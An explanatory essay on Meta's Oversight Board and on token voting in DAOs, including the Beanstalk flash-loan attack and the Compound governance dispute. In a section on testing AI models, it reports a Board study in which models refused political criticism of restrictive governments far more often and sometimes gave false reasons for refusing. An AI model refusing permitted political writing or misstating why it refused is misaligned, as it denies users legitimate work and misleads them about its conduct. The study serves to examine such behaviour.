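Reddit's moderators could put pressure on the company only by disrupting the site, because nothing obliged Reddit to listen to them. Meta has promised to obey a small group of outsiders, its Oversight Board, on a narrow range of questions. The Board is an independent oversight body, meaning an appointed group outside a company's management that reviews its decisions under published rules. It can order Meta to restore or remove individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

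Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced its plan for an outside board in 2018. A political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the personal details of millions of users without their consent, and critics held Facebook partly responsible for violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Kenji Yoshino, a Board member and constitutional lawyer at New York University, said in the podcast episode *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that the Board was "born out of utter crisis", not out of idealism. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020.

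### Who sits on it and what it can decide

The charter Facebook published in 2019 sets out the Board's powers and how its members are chosen. Facebook picked the first co-chairs, who then worked with the company to choose the other founding members. Members have since led the search for new colleagues, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint those chosen. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. In the summer of 2026, the Board had 20 members from many countries and professions.

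The trust that holds the board's money is irrevocable, so Meta can't respond to a ruling it dislikes by taking back what it has already paid in. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member decided a case.

A case goes through these steps:

1. A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can appeal to the Board, either about their own post or about someone else's that Meta left up. Meta can also refer cases itself.
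2. A committee of members picks a few cases, looking for difficult ones that could affect many people.
3. Meta looks at the post again. If it admits a mistake, the Board may publish a short "summary decision".
4. Otherwise, a panel of five members questions Meta, reads comments from the public and drafts a ruling. A majority of the whole Board must approve it.
5. Meta carries out the ruling within seven days, unless that would break the law.
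6. The Board can add recommendations about Meta's rules or systems. Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days, but it may refuse.

Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion on a general question, and the answer does not bind it.

Yoshino compares the panel's work to a court reviewing a law. Members first ask whether Meta applied its own rules correctly. They then ask whether the rules themselves respect international human rights law, for example by giving users fair notice of what they may not post.

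Users can start this process, and the public and organizations submitted more than 11,000 comments in the Board's first five years, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. But users don't elect the members or vote on the rules, and the Board decides which appeals to hear, so this is oversight by appointed experts, not user democracy. A good reason for this is that a body that protects unpopular speech sometimes has to rule against what most users want. The drawback is that users can't replace members whose judgment they don't trust.

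### From an edited video to a label

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a short video of President Joe Biden. In the original footage, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest and kissed her on the cheek. Someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately, and the caption called him a pedophile. Another user reported the post and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the Board.

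Meta's rule against manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. The Biden video was edited without AI, and it misrepresented what he did, not what he said. In February 2024 the Board agreed with Meta that the post broke no rule and could stay up. It also called the rule incoherent and recommended labeling altered content more widely instead of removing it.

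Meta started labeling AI-created and altered content in May 2024. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, users saw more than 360 million labeled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram over 29 days that October. They clicked the labels on 6 million of the Facebook items (about 2 percent) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 4 percent). People can read a label without clicking on it, so a low click rate doesn't make the labels useless.

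So in this case the Board's recommendation changed what hundreds of millions of people see, even though its binding ruling changed nothing. The recommendation did not solve the problem of deepfakes, and in September 2026 the Board was still criticizing Meta's rules on them (Bell 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). The same month, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

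### Whether Meta obeys

The hardest test of Meta's promise came from Cambodia. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech he streamed on his Facebook page. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the Board ordered Meta to remove it. According to Yoshino, members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have blocked Facebook or shut down the country's internet.

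Meta removed the video, as the Board's decision required, at some risk to its business. Cambodia's government barred the Board's members from the country. The Board had also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which would have gone much further, but that part of the decision was advisory and Meta refused.

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and referred the decision to the Board. In May the Board upheld the suspension but found that no rule allowed an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to set a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board also recommended a plan for handling crises, which Meta introduced 15 months later, in August 2022.

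Yoshino says Meta has always kept its promise to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, which now number more than 200. That is a much better record than Facebook's user votes, which never produced a binding result. The promise is also easier to keep, because most of these rulings affect only one post. The Hun Sen case was a rare exception.

### What the 75 percent counts

The Board has also made more than 300 recommendations, and its five-year report states that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. News coverage repeats the figure, including MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. But the Board's annual report for 2024 counts 317 recommendations, and its figure of 74 percent combines those implemented, those in progress and those that Meta says describe work it already does. A table in the report separates these categories.

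| Status on August 18, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
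| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 243 of 315 recommendations, or 77 percent. That doesn't quite match 74 percent of 317, so the Board may have used different dates or counting rules for the two figures. This small difference matters less than the fact that the headline figure combines recommendations Meta carried out in full with others it did not. Published evidence shows that Meta carried out 60 in full, fewer than one in five. Adding those it carried out in part brings the total to 107, about a third.

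A third is a minimum, since Meta may have made changes without publishing proof. The number has also risen from a year earlier, when the Board had evidence of full or partial implementation for only 75 recommendations. But some of the 89 in progress may never be finished, and the Board did not cause anything Meta was already doing. An Engadget report, *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, makes the milder claim that Meta agreed to "at least some changes" in response to 75 percent of recommendations, but even that goes further than the table supports. A percentage also counts a clearer sentence in a policy the same as a new system for handling wars.

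Meta publishes its own reports on the Board twice a year. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this number doesn't show how much of the advice Meta took. Meta's categories can also overstate how much it followed. For example, it classed the advice on Community Notes as partly implemented without accepting the Board's reporting schedule.

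According to Meta figures that Turner reports, the rate at which the company notified users about government-requested removals rose over a year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. The Board's data team makes its own assessments and asks Meta for proof, but it depends on the company for much of that proof because nobody outside Meta can see most of its enforcement systems.

### Why the advice mattered more

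When Yoshino interviewed for the Board, he kept asking whether its decisions were binding, because he did not want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". He now thinks the Board's recommendations have had the biggest impact. He says many of the binding rulings corrected obvious mistakes that had slipped through.

One of Yoshino's examples is a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Yoshino argues that anyone who looked at it properly would have seen that it encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, which Meta's rules already prohibited. The Board ordered Meta to remove the post, but that fixed only one case. It was more useful to ask why the moderators had missed it, and the Board also asked Meta to get better at recognizing such attacks in pictures.

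The Board's caseload supports him. Of its 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta conceded the mistake after the Board took up the case.

The effects of the Board's recommendations are harder to measure, but there are some figures. The Board asked Meta to find alternatives to penalizing people for minor violations, and since early 2025 first-time offenders have been able to avoid a strike on their account by completing a short lesson about the rules. In three months nearly 3 million people started the lesson, and more than 80 percent finished it. This is good evidence that the recommendation spared many users a penalty, but it doesn't show whether they learned anything from the lesson.

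The Board also asked Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people the company had designated as dangerous. No other word had caused more removals under Meta's rules. After the change, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5 percent. But the Board compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 without a comparison group, and the wars in Gaza and Lebanon could have changed how often people used the word, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the new rule.

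Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, said in the same podcast that the value of the recommendations surprised her. She had heard from senior people at Meta who had opposed the Board for years and later came to like it, because it did much of the policy team's hardest thinking. The Board was often telling managers how to fix something they already wanted to fix, which helps explain why Meta took so much of its advice.

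### Few cases and a narrow remit

Critics have long complained that the Board hears too few cases and takes too long to decide them. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals, about 8,600 for every decision it issued. A case can take months, and by then most people who would see the post have already seen it. But the Board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, as it did in 2023 with a video of a kidnapping during the October 7 attack on Israel.

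Klonick calls the complaint that the Board hears too few cases misguided. She thinks most of these disputes involve simple errors that Meta is happy to correct, so hearing more of them would add little. That is a fair defense of the Board as a source of policy, but it doesn't help the hundreds of thousands of people whose appeals the Board never took up. The appeals also come disproportionately from richer countries. In 2024, the United States and Canada accounted for 33 percent of appeals and Europe for 25 percent, while Central and South Asia, which includes India, accounted for 7 percent and sub-Saharan Africa for 3 percent.

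The second complaint is that the Board's remit was too narrow. In July 2020, before the Board had heard a case, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Board's American members to resign unless they gained the power to deal quickly with voter suppression and climate denial on Facebook (Accountable Tech, *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members*, 2020). The Board could rule on individual posts, but not on the system that determined which posts people saw or on the advertising that paid for it.

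The board's scope has grown slowly since then. It now covers posts on Threads and the use of warning screens, and in 2026 the board began a trial of reviewing account bans, which are among users' biggest frustrations. By June it had found that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

The Board also depends on Meta for information. For years Meta ran a program called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. A whistleblower revealed to the public how it worked, and the Board complained that Meta had not been fully open with it. The Board then investigated the program and made 32 recommendations. Meta changed how it chose the accounts and shortened the delays that had left harmful posts online for days or longer.

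Problems with cross-check continued. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta's handling of elections after it wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States. Meta had also acted against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board asked why cross-check had not covered these accounts. The Board could demand an explanation, but its earlier recommendations had not prevented the errors.

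### January 2025 and the calls to resign

In January 2025, Meta dropped outside fact-checking in the United States without consulting the Board. At the same time, it loosened its rules on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and other groups and individuals responded with an open letter asking the board's members to resign together. They wrote that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*). A spokesman for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics named after the official board, told Fast Company that Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" the members and that the experiment had failed (*What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?*, 2025).

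Meta had not broken a promise, because the charter lets it ask the Board for advice on a policy but does not require it to. The company could therefore bypass the Board on the decisions that mattered most, which is the most serious weakness in the design. If Meta had been required to consult the Board before any major change, and to explain publicly if it went against the Board's advice, the January changes would at least have been slower and more visible.

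The members stayed, and in April 2025 they publicly criticized the new policies. Yoshino's general defense of the Board is that people should compare it with having no Board. He says members see only a small part of Meta's operations, but far more than anyone else outside the company. A mass resignation would have attracted attention for a few weeks and then left users without an outside appeal. But if members never resign, Meta has no reason to fear their strongest threat.

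Other critics say that the Board protects Meta from regulation by making the company look accountable. Yoshino disputes this, saying he has seen no evidence for it. He does not think the Board delayed the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to manage risks and explain their decisions to users. The European Union adopted that law in 2022, two years after the Board started work. One example can't settle the question, since nobody knows what legislators elsewhere would have done without the Board. But the critics have to show that the Board weakened or delayed some particular law, and the European case counts against them.

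### The money runs down

Meta committed $130 million when the Board started in 2020 and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost. Reuters reported that Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024. The Board's annual report describes that round as a $30 million contribution to keep it running through 2027, which sounds like much less. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cites a total of more than $280 million received by May 2026. The first two commitments alone add up to $280 million, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 money the total includes.

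In 2026 Meta cut the Board's funding significantly and signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Meta was also moving moderation work from people to automated systems and looking for savings to help pay for its AI data centers.

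On May 28, 2026, the Board announced that Meta would add enough money to keep it running through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, reports that the amount was $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. In his announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. But the company had transferred only half of the money for 2028, because talks about the Board's future were still going on.

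The trust has worked as intended, since Meta cannot punish the Board for a ruling by taking money back. But it does not oblige Meta to pay again, so it binds the company only until the existing money runs out. Members who want the Board to survive now have a reason to avoid angering Meta, even though no one can dismiss them for a decision. The criticism in September and October 2026 suggests that this has not silenced them.

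The model is also expensive. Dividing $280 million by 200 rulings gives $1.4 million per ruling. This overstates the cost of a ruling, because the money also paid for the recommendations and some of it may be unspent. Even so, a smaller company could not afford to copy the Board in its current form.

### Testing AI models

Board members have grown more interested in advising AI companies, which could also bring in new money. Some of those companies have privately signaled that they are open to this, according to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, which summarizes Engadget's reporting. The Board needs changes to its legal documents before it can take on other clients, and Meta has so far declined to go ahead with those changes. As recently as March 2026, Turner described the Board as "increasingly positioned to serve as an industry-wide resource".

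The Board has begun to study AI models anyway. In July 2026 it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026), which examined whether AI models refuse to criticize governments that punish criticism. Bell (2026) wrote in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. One of the models it tested, however, was Meta's.

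Researchers tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they picked four targets, such as the head of state by name or the government in general. They wrote seven requests about each target, including one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick, and sent each one to every model five times. Of the 14,000 requests sent, 13,524 produced usable answers. The requests were all in English and sent from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking.

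The models refused 34 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Refusal rates on the other five requests did not differ significantly between the two groups of places. The models declined to give political opinions 41 percent of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests to justify or satirize violence.

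| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

Sometimes a model gave a false reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would not write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it wrote one against Donald Trump or King Charles every time. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

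The overall gap is large, and human reviewers found that the software had classified 97 percent of a sample of answers correctly. The cause is much less certain. The models may have learned caution from their training data, or companies may have added it deliberately. The answers also often mentioned danger to protesters, which is greater in the restrictive places regardless of their laws on criticism. Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, higher than one of the restrictive ones. This suggests political sensitivity matters as well as local law.

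A table comparing Taiwan with the other permissive places gives different rates from the main text for Google's, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. Swapping the Google and DeepSeek labels, and the labels for the two OpenAI models, makes the numbers agree, so this is probably a labeling error. It does not affect the three models in the table above. Companies have released newer models since the test.

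The Board advised AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a refusal is due to a law or company policy. Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, but no AI company has promised to respond to them.

On October 1, 2026, the Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board argued that any overseer needs a diverse membership, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees, according to a summary by Sina Finance (2026). The Board's own finances show how hard independence is to achieve. Yoshino and another member, Ronaldo Lemos, had already argued in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* that the Board's principles would suit AI companies.

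### Why no other platform joined

When Meta created the Board, its supporters hoped that other platforms would join it or build their own, but none has. The Oversight Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* urges every platform to accept some form of independent oversight. Yoshino says he approached people he knew at other companies and was repeatedly turned away.

He gives three reasons. Rivals saw the Board as under Meta's control and worried about showing it confidential information. They also expected that Meta would get any credit for their joining. Finally, the Board publishes its decisions, so other companies could read them for free. Some people told him they loved the opinions and saw no need to sign up.

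Other companies could read the Board's opinions for free and learn its reasoning without having to follow it or give their users a right of appeal. That explains why they would not pay for advice, but they avoided binding rulings for the simpler reason that nobody was forcing them to accept any. Klonick spoke to people at TikTok, YouTube and other companies that had considered boards of their own, and the main reason they gave for not creating one was that their reputations were not suffering the way Meta's was.

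Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, many companies would pay for it from the beginning, and it would not be the only such body. He doubts that AI companies will set up anything similar until they have a crisis as large as the one that led Meta to create its board.

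## Allocating votes by tokens, as DAOs do

Meta obeys the Oversight Board's rulings because it promised to, and it could stop. The founders of decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, wanted votes that no operator could ignore. A DAO's members vote with digital tokens, and in many DAOs a program then carries out the result without anyone's permission. But anyone can buy votes by buying tokens.

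### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers copy and keep in agreement, so that no single owner can alter it. Ethereum and some other blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A DAO is a group that controls such programs by voting. Many of the largest run financial services, such as Compound's lending service and Uniswap's exchange. The crypto news site ForkLog put the number of DAOs in 2026 at more than 12,000, with about $28 billion in assets.

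Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, describe the usual procedure:

1. The founders create tokens. They keep some for the team and investors and often give others away to early users. After that, people trade them freely. Each token normally counts as one vote.
2. In many DAOs, holders must assign their tokens to a delegate before anyone can vote with them. Holders can name themselves.
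3. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal.
4. After a delay, the software records how many votes each delegate has, and voting opens for a fixed period.
5. The proposal passes if a majority of the votes favor it and the total reaches a quorum, which DAOs count in tokens, not people.
6. The contract carries out the proposal, often after another delay.

In a DAO that votes on the blockchain itself, anybody can tell the contract to execute a proposal that has passed. By contrast, a LambdaMOO ballot needed a wizard to put it into effect, and Facebook could set a result aside. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs and found that 24 vote on the blockchain. The other 24 vote on a website called Snapshot, because voting on a blockchain requires a fee. A few trusted people then have to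 carry out the result, and they can block it by doing nothing.

Even a fully automatic vote can affect only what the contract controls. It can send money, change an interest rate or replace another program on the blockchain. It can't make a company hire someone or train a model, though it can withhold payment until the company does.

People can also overrule the code if enough of them agree. The first such organization, The DAO, lost about $50 million to a hacker in 2016 before it had started operating. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the blockchain that undid the theft, and those who objected kept the old one running as Ethereum Classic. This split was a fork, like the Spanish Wikipedia editors' departure.

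### Who holds the votes

Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, counted the smallest number of delegates who together held more than half the votes. It was 8 at Compound, 11 at Uniswap and 18 at ENS, which manages names on Ethereum. In a larger study, *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023), fewer than ten participants controlled a majority in 17 of 21 DAOs, and three or fewer did in 12 of them. One person can control several accounts, so the true numbers may be lower.

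*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that in September 2025 the ten largest holders still had more than half the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs. Founders and staff are often among the largest holders. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, in 7.5 percent of which project contributors had, on average, enough votes to decide matters alone.

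Turnout figures vary, partly because researchers can count people, delegates or tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an average of 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent at ordinary corporations. ForkLog reports about 20 percent for DAOs. Many tokens can't be used to vote. In the 36 DAOs that require holders to register, an average of only 21 percent of eligible tokens were registered. A tenth of all eligible tokens sat in accounts at commercial exchanges, whose customers generally can't vote with them. When the exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, an outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

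Many small holders also misunderstand the process. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of the votes at ENS on an average day came from accounts with no voting power, probably because their owners hadn't realized they first had to name themselves as delegates.

Concentrated power doesn't always change the result. Fritsch and colleagues found that Compound's large delegates, who together held 90 percent of the votes, disagreed with all the others on only 6 of 84 proposals. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but small voters may have followed the large ones, since DAOs usually show each vote as soon as it is cast. LambdaMOO hid its running totals until a ballot closed, and only one of the 48 DAOs does the same.

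### How five holders can win

Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens and 10,000 holders. The five largest holders own 12,000 tokens each, which together is 6 percent of the total. On a typical proposal, holders vote with 100,000 tokens, or 10 percent. If the five vote yes and everyone else who votes says no, the proposal passes by 60,000 to 40,000, although the five are only 0.05 percent of the holders. They could also meet a quorum of 4 percent of the tokens by themselves. The others could outvote them only if turnout rose above 12 percent.

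If a share *t* of the tokens takes part in a vote, anyone with more than *t*/2 can win. Fritsch and colleagues found that less than 15 percent of circulating tokens took part in an average vote at Compound and Uniswap, so holding 7.5 percent was enough to win.

An outsider can also work out what it costs to win. To beat all 100,000 of the usual votes in this example, a buyer needs 100,001 tokens. At $10 each, they cost about $1 million, or somewhat more because buying so many would raise the price. If the DAO's treasury holds $5 million in other currencies, the buyer could propose taking it all and make a large profit, even if the tokens became worthless. In the 2024 survey, Feichtinger and colleagues checked 26 DAOs for this danger. They found that the treasury was fairly often worth more than all the tokens available for voting, but rarely when they excluded the DAO's own tokens, which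 would probably lose value in an attack.

### Beanstalk and Compound

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority immediately carry out a proposal submitted at least 24 hours earlier. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal, waited a day and took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral.

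The attacker used the borrowed money to acquire about 80 percent of Beanstalk's votes, then passed the proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loan, all in that one transaction, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker made about $76 million. The 24-hour wait didn't prevent the attack because the attacker didn't need any votes until the wait ended. If Beanstalk had counted only tokens held the day before, the tokens acquired with the loan would have carried no votes.

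The dispute at Compound lasted months and involved no such trick. A trader known as Humpy proposed three times that Compound transfer some of its own tokens, COMP, to a fund Humpy's group controlled. The stated purpose was to earn a return for COMP holders.

| Proposal | Submitted in 2024 | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | May 6 | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
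| 279 | July 15 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289 | July 24 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The third request was worth about $24 million, as The Block reported in *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Over four months, 29 accounts connected with the plan had gathered about 682,000 COMP, less than 7 percent of the total supply. They had borrowed 118,089 of them from Compound's own lending service. Most of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to respond. Only 57 accounts voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

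Pahari and colleagues suggest that opponents had relaxed after winning twice. The vote counts only partly support this. More votes opposed the third proposal than the second, but the 710,978 votes against the first would have been enough to defeat the third.

Compound's members had no way to stop a proposal that had passed, so they negotiated. Humpy's group agreed to cancel it, and in return Compound promised a program that would share profits with COMP holders. In August the members voted 1,398,783 to 0 to let an appointed group cancel dangerous proposals. That was more votes than both sides together had cast on Proposal 289.

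Humpy had bought and borrowed tokens on open markets and voted within the rules, but many members called Proposal 289 an attack. If a DAO sells votes to anyone who wants them, it is hard to explain why this buyer was illegitimate without appealing to some idea of membership that the tokens don't record.

### Buying votes without the tokens

A briber can also pay token holders for their votes without buying the tokens. Someone with 10 tokens at $10 each would lose $50 if a bad proposal halved the price. But their 10 votes will almost never decide the result, so selling them probably won't change whether they lose the $50. They might reasonably accept $1. A large holder would charge more because they have more votes and more to lose.

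Feichtinger and colleagues describe Paladin Lending, a service that organized this trade. Holders put tokens into a pool, and other people paid a fee to vote with those tokens for a time. The pool was too small for an attack to succeed with its votes alone. Researchers have also built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would buy votes in secret so that nobody could organize against them. As of 2024, no one was known to be running one.

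Delegates are another target for bribes. They may control millions of votes while owning few tokens, so a fall in the token price costs them little. But most have public reputations to protect, which makes an open bribe risky.

### Delays, locks and vetoes

A delay before execution gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike a result, but it also holds up urgent repairs. Most of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain wait one to three days, but nine don't wait at all. To prevent surprises like the one at Compound, three of the 48 DAOs extend voting by two days when a proposal reaches its quorum late, and a fourth, Lido, accepts only "no" votes on the last day. These rules have very little downside, so it is surprising that so few DAOs use them.

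Some DAOs let people vote only with tokens they have locked up, so that voters can't sell their tokens before the consequences of a vote arrive. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in *Management Science*, offers some support for this. It found that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth, but less so when tokens are hard to sell and holders have long-term incentives. In Pahari's sample, none of the DAOs with locks had been taken over by someone buying tokens.

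But a lock can last four years. Many holders don't want to wait that long, so they hand their tokens to a company that locks them, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. One such company, Convex, has 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, a large exchange, and another, Aura, has 65 percent in Balancer. The locks kept out hostile buyers, but they also gave intermediaries most of the votes in these DAOs.

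A veto is the most direct protection against a takeover. Of ten known attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, five failed, and Pahari and colleagues attribute the failures to trusted people who could cancel a proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, the vetoer canceled a proposal to seize the treasury after a majority of votes supported it. But a veto can also defeat a proposal that most members sincerely want, because it gives a small group the final decision, much as LambdaMOO's wizards had after 1996.

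Delegation was supposed to make up for low turnout, since a busy holder can rely on someone who reads the proposals. ENS required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and about 60 percent of holders then had some representation in an average vote. Elsewhere, delegation has often concentrated voting power further. At Gitcoin, which funds public projects, the ten largest voters' combined share was 19.5 percentage points higher with delegated votes than with direct ones. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points to one likely reason. A leading website for choosing delegates lets users sort delegates by how many votes they already have, but gives users little help in finding one who shares their views.

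### Giving each person a vote

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, tried to balance its Token House, where votes depended on tokens, with a second chamber, the Citizens' House, where they did not. This required Optimism to decide who counted as a citizen. After three years of trying different answers, it announced a public definition with three categories of citizen in *Governance in Season 8*, and warned that citizenship in one season didn't guarantee it in the next.

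By 2026 Optimism had suspended the Citizens' House. A reader replying to *Governance Update #12* listed the reasons as falling participation, a change in business strategy and a wish to simplify, and asked what would now balance the token holders' power. The Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* had said that a board of technical advisers would continue unchanged, but the Foundation later asked the Token House to dissolve it. Its *Council Dissolution Proposal* noted that the Citizens' House would not vote.

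Optimism's second chamber had little power even while it met. In *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that neither house could execute code and that members relied on the Foundation even to create proposals. Voters endorsed the petition. Although Optimism's constitution looked more democratic than Compound's, its members therefore had less automatic power.

Quadratic voting tries to limit rich holders without a second chamber. A holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens:

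votes = √tokens

Someone with 100 times as many tokens as you therefore gets only 10 times as many votes. But a rich holder can get more votes by splitting their tokens among several accounts. If they divide *T* tokens equally among *k* accounts, they get *k* × √(*T*/*k*) = √(*kT*) votes.

| How 10,000 tokens are divided | One token, one vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 account with 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 100 |
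| 100 accounts with 100 tokens each | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 accounts with 1 token each | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The middle row could describe 100 ordinary members or one rich member with 100 accounts, and the software can't distinguish between them. With enough accounts, the rich member recovers every vote the formula removed. Ordinary token voting doesn't have this weakness because splitting tokens across accounts adds no votes, which is the main reason DAOs count tokens and not people.

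Both quadratic voting and one vote per person therefore need proof of personhood, some way to show that each account belongs to a different person. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's eyes for this purpose. Existing methods are imperfect, and many blockchain users dislike identity checks on principle.

The checks also discourage people from voting. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, lets anyone own its tokens but verifies the identity of those who want to vote, and only 0.43 percent of its tokens are registered. At Nexus Mutual, which checks everyone before they can own a token, the figure is 72 percent. ICANN lost more than half of its registrants at a similar step in 2000. Even perfect proof of personhood wouldn't stop people from selling their votes.

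### DAOs that stopped voting

Several large DAOs suspended or abandoned voting in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 the team behind Jupiter, a crypto exchange, halted all voting until 2026. Kash Dhanda, a team member, said the structure "isn't working as intended", according to DL News' *Solana exchange Jupiter pauses DAO voting amid ‘breakdown in trust’*. Members had complained that the team had too many votes. The team had received 20 percent of the tokens, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter DAO Pauses Voting After Backlash Over Team's Voting Power*.

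The same month, Yuga Labs proposed closing ApeCoin's DAO and replacing it with a new organization, ForkLog reported. Scroll's DAO suspended its work in January 2026 after its leader left, at a time when people were confused about which proposals were under discussion. That month, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) concluded that its own organization "can't look like the typical DAO".

In October 2026 Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, voted to shut itself down. The proposal passed on the second attempt, after the DAO had cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, valued 300 million tokens at about $26,000.

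Automatic execution binds an operator only if the members control the programs that run the votes, and many founders kept that control. Jupiter's team stopped its members' votes with an announcement on X, though it promised that voting would return. Supporters can fairly describe some of these changes as repairs to a young institution.

### Token votes over AI

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a community could govern the training of an AI model in this way, and divides the decisions into three groups.

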